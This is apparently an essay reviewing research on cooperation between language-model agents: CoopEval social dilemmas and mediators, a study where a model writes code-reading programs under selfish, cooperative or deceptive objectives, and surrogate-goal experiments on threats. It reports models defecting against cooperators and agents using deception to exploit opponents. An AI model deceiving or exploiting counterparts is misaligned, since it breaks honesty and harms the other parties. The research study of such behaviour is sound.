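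When the models played each game once with no further arrangements, the five newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed in only about a fifth of cases. It also earned the least, averaging −0.13 on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The other models averaged between 0.09 and 0.14.

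In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who cooperates half the time against a constant defector averages 0.5, while the defector averages 2. If the first player always defected too, each would average 1.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more. Under these *replicator dynamics*, a model's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The more cooperative models died out, and the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

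This is fairly direct evidence that unprotected cooperation loses, but the other models did not set out to exploit GPT-4o. They could not read its instructions, and they defected against everybody because defection had the higher payoff. Bobbesia would benefit in the same way by leaving Bob with the default instruction. GPT-4o is also an odd example of restraint, because it sometimes correctly identified the dominant action in its written reasoning, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

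### Programs that read the opponent's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had a language model, Kimi-K2, write Python programs that receive the opponent's source code as input. Two programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, after which the model could read the opponent's last program and rewrite its own. Each run consisted of ten such matches, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing. They repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

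The model wrote its programs under one of three objectives: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to do so using deception wherever it helped.

All three kinds of agent earned most against the cooperative kind. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative ones, but only to an extent that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call "moderate", and the deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents. This looks better for cooperation than the CoopEval result, but these cooperative agents did not cooperate unconditionally. Their instructions ruled out exploiting others but allowed self-defence. According to a classification of the programs by a second model, GPT-4o, the cooperative agents relied heavily on countermeasures against what the opponent's previous program had done. The experiment therefore tests cooperation with defences, and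 it has no group of agents that cooperate whatever the opponent does.

The experiment is also a limited test of conditional instructions. The researchers traced how much each program used the opponent's code while running. This use was highest in the first match and then dropped sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, ending up as variants of tit for tat. The agents still reacted to each other, since the judge classed only 9.9% of their later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. But the programs now mostly responded to the opponent's past behaviour rather than its current instruction.

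The shift to tit for tat makes sense in a ten-round game, because a program that loses the first round can retaliate in the second and so gains little by analysing code in advance. Alice and Bob play only once, so the shift is weak evidence of what the models would write for a game like theirs.

The long-run results also depended on the game. Under replicator dynamics, a population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish agents took over. Kimi-K2 wrote every program, so the results might differ for models that write code in other styles.

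Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Reasoning step by step helped a great deal, raising the accuracy of a smaller model, Mistral Small, from 40% to 80% on the original code.

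This ability could help agents recognise instructions that differ in wording but have the same effect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), written at about the same time, also proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code. But an accuracy of 88% is too low for Aliceland. If each commission independently missed one true match in eight and then invaded, each country's expected payoff would be about 0.72, slightly below the 0.75 from default play in the mixed equilibrium. The published accuracy figures do not separate missed matches from the opposite mistake of classifying an exploitative program as harmless, by which a country loses 5 points in the Demand Game.

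### Choosing a mediator

Another part of CoopEval is closer to the parliaments' problem. Tewolde and colleagues added several mechanisms to the four dilemmas, including a mediator whose published plan can depend on who has delegated to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, but defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by staying out.

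Each model proposed a mediator, without a plan supplied by the researchers. The players then voted on the proposals and could each approve several, and the game used the one with the most approvals. With contracts, the models similarly proposed and voted on payments that would depend on what each player did. The other mechanisms let players see past behaviour, either because they met the same opponent again or because they could look up a new opponent's record.

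The table gives the average payoffs over all four games, on the same scale, where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. The last column shows the average after replicator dynamics, which the researchers could not compute for reputation.

| Mechanism | What a player's treatment can depend on | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same opponent's past actions | 0.59 | 0.99 |
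| Reputation | A new opponent's past actions | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer record | Also the past actions of earlier opponents | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | Who else has delegated | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Actions in the game, through payments | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition, reputation and contracts depend on players' actions. Only the mediator conditions on something like an instruction, because it responds to a player's choice to hand over the decision before anyone moves.

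The models were good at designing mediators. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, mostly because of proposals by the weaker models and, in one game, GPT-5.2. One good proposal was usually enough, since the others could be voted down.

Some models had more trouble using a mediator than designing one. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even to the winning proposal. With a mediator, GPT-4o averaged only 0.24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged about 0.86. GPT-4o thus missed most of the gains from cooperation, whereas without a mechanism it did worse than if everyone had defected.

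Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can support cooperation in equilibrium, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theory does not settle which one agents will reach. The high payoffs show that the newer models mostly reached the cooperative one. Their written reasoning was usually based on self-interest and equilibrium play, so their cooperation does not seem to depend on unusual kindness.

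Aliceland and Bobbesia would have a harder time. The vote gave all the players the same text, so no model had to recognise a differently worded instruction. It was also fairly clear what cooperation meant in each dilemma, which is less true of the Demand Game, where somebody has to get the desert. The experiment also can't show whether players keep their commitments, because the mediator acts for them and they can't break its rules. Tewolde and colleagues leave games between programs that read each other's code to future work.

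Conditioning on actions gave more uneven results. Contracts produced the highest average payoff, but Claude earned 0.56 while Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. With reputation, the models cooperated less with opponents who had just cooperated than with opponents who had no record yet, so a good record brought a player little benefit.

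### Acting on altered payoffs

A matched instruction works as intended only if the representatives follow it. In the Demand Game, Alice must treat a meeting of the two leaders as if it were a war, even though she may know it does her country no harm. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow such instructions.

In the experiments, models advise people who face threats. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the *surrogate* version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. David has no reason to care about this, but the researchers wanted the models to react as though he did. They wrote 101 such scenarios with GPT-4's help and asked each model for its decision 20 times per scenario, to see whether it gave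 in to both threats equally often.

They compared several ways of giving the order:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained a model, GPT-3.5, to give the same responses to surrogate threats as to ordinary ones.
- A three-step method first asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, the model rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation.

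The plain prompt did much worse than the other two. Fine-tuning matched the responses most closely, with the three-step method close behind. But fine-tuning had larger side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn without anybody making a threat, it changed the model's behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-step method, depending on the model. With GPT-3.5, the three-step method produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model so often refused to rewrite the threats.

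In the last step of the three-step method, the model no longer knows that the original threat was harmless, which is an advantage in the Demand Game. Oesterheld and colleagues worried that a model that knew this would give in less often. If Alice remembers that a clash of leaders does her country no harm, she might likewise claim the desert more often than she would have with an army, leaving Bobbesia worse off.

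The results come from models that are now more than two years old, and the researchers had to adjust their prompts before they could measure anything. Some models at first refused to give in to any threat, and others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake pineapple pizzas, about as often as to real ones. The threats were also scripted. No opponent chose between threatening David's reputation and threatening to burn money, so it remains untested whether a surrogate goal would redirect threats. The instruction to the model also didn't depend on what the opponent's representative had been told, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out the refraining instruction only without the condition attached to it.

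The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test the earlier decision, when a model chooses or recommends a commitment. It wants to see whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs later, including when a user asks for such a commitment, and whether they suggest an SPI where one would clearly help. The first tests would be conversations, followed by negotiations between models that delegate to other agents. The Center's research agenda reports no results. The researchers' informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, but the researchers expect clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations.

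### How often an SPI is available

Even a perfectly obedient representative doesn't help if the game has no SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld estimated how common SPIs are by randomly generating 50,000 two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, 350,000 in all, with every payoff drawn independently from between 0 and 1. They then removed the dominated actions and searched by computer for SPIs under different kinds of commitment.

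Instructions to play some of the original actions under altered payoffs, as in the Demand Game, allowed an SPI in 6.41% of the games. The table compares these with other kinds of instructions, including token games. It also separates the games into those where only one player can gain, those where both can gain and prefer the same SPI, and those where both can gain but prefer different SPIs.

| Commitment | Any SPI (%) | Only one player gains (%) | Same favourite (%) | Different favourites (%) |
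|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed joint plan | 7.51 | 0 | 4.85 | 2.66 |
| Altered payoffs | 6.41 | 0 | 6.19 | 0.22 |
| Altered payoffs and payments | 12.10 | 0 | 4.67 | 7.43 |
| Token game | 9.03 | 0.99 | 4.88 | 3.17 |
| Token game and destroying payoffs | 10.64 | 2.60 | 4.87 | 3.17 |
| Token game and payments | 46.32 | 33.03 | 4.94 | 8.35 |

Altered payoffs rank last in the first column because they depend on actions that dominance has ruled out, like the two unarmed actions in the Demand Game, and large random games have few of these. More flexible instructions help only a little. The share rises to 7.44% if the instructions can list the same action twice with different payoffs, so that the representatives treat the copies as separate actions. Without copies, it rises to 8.46% if the representatives also avoid actions that do worse than some random mixture of others.

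In 71% of the games where token games with payments allow an SPI, only one player can gain. The other player loses nothing by agreeing, but has no reason to make an effort to do so. Counting only the games in which both players can gain, the large apparent advantage of token games with payments shrinks to 13.29% against 6.41%.

Players agree on a favourite SPI most often with altered payoffs: both have the same favourite in about 97% of the games where altered payoffs allow an SPI. Two parliaments that found such an SPI would therefore seldom have a dispute like the one over DL and DL′. Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured each player's gain by assuming that all outcomes left after removing dominated actions were equally likely, so players with other expectations might disagree more often.

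The figure of 6.41% is a poor estimate of how often real disputes resemble the one over the desert. It includes games that dominance reduces to a single outcome, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is no doubt about which equilibrium the representatives will reach. It also leaves out games structured like the Demand Game, in which three of the four default outcomes have an unarmed counterpart with exactly the same payoffs. Such ties practically never occur when a computer draws every payoff at random from a continuous range, but real conflicts may well contain them, since winning a desert can be worth the same whether a country sends its army or its leader.

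Sauerberg and Oesterheld also assumed in their simulation that the players commit jointly. They did not count the games in which one player could safely have adopted their half of the SPI alone.
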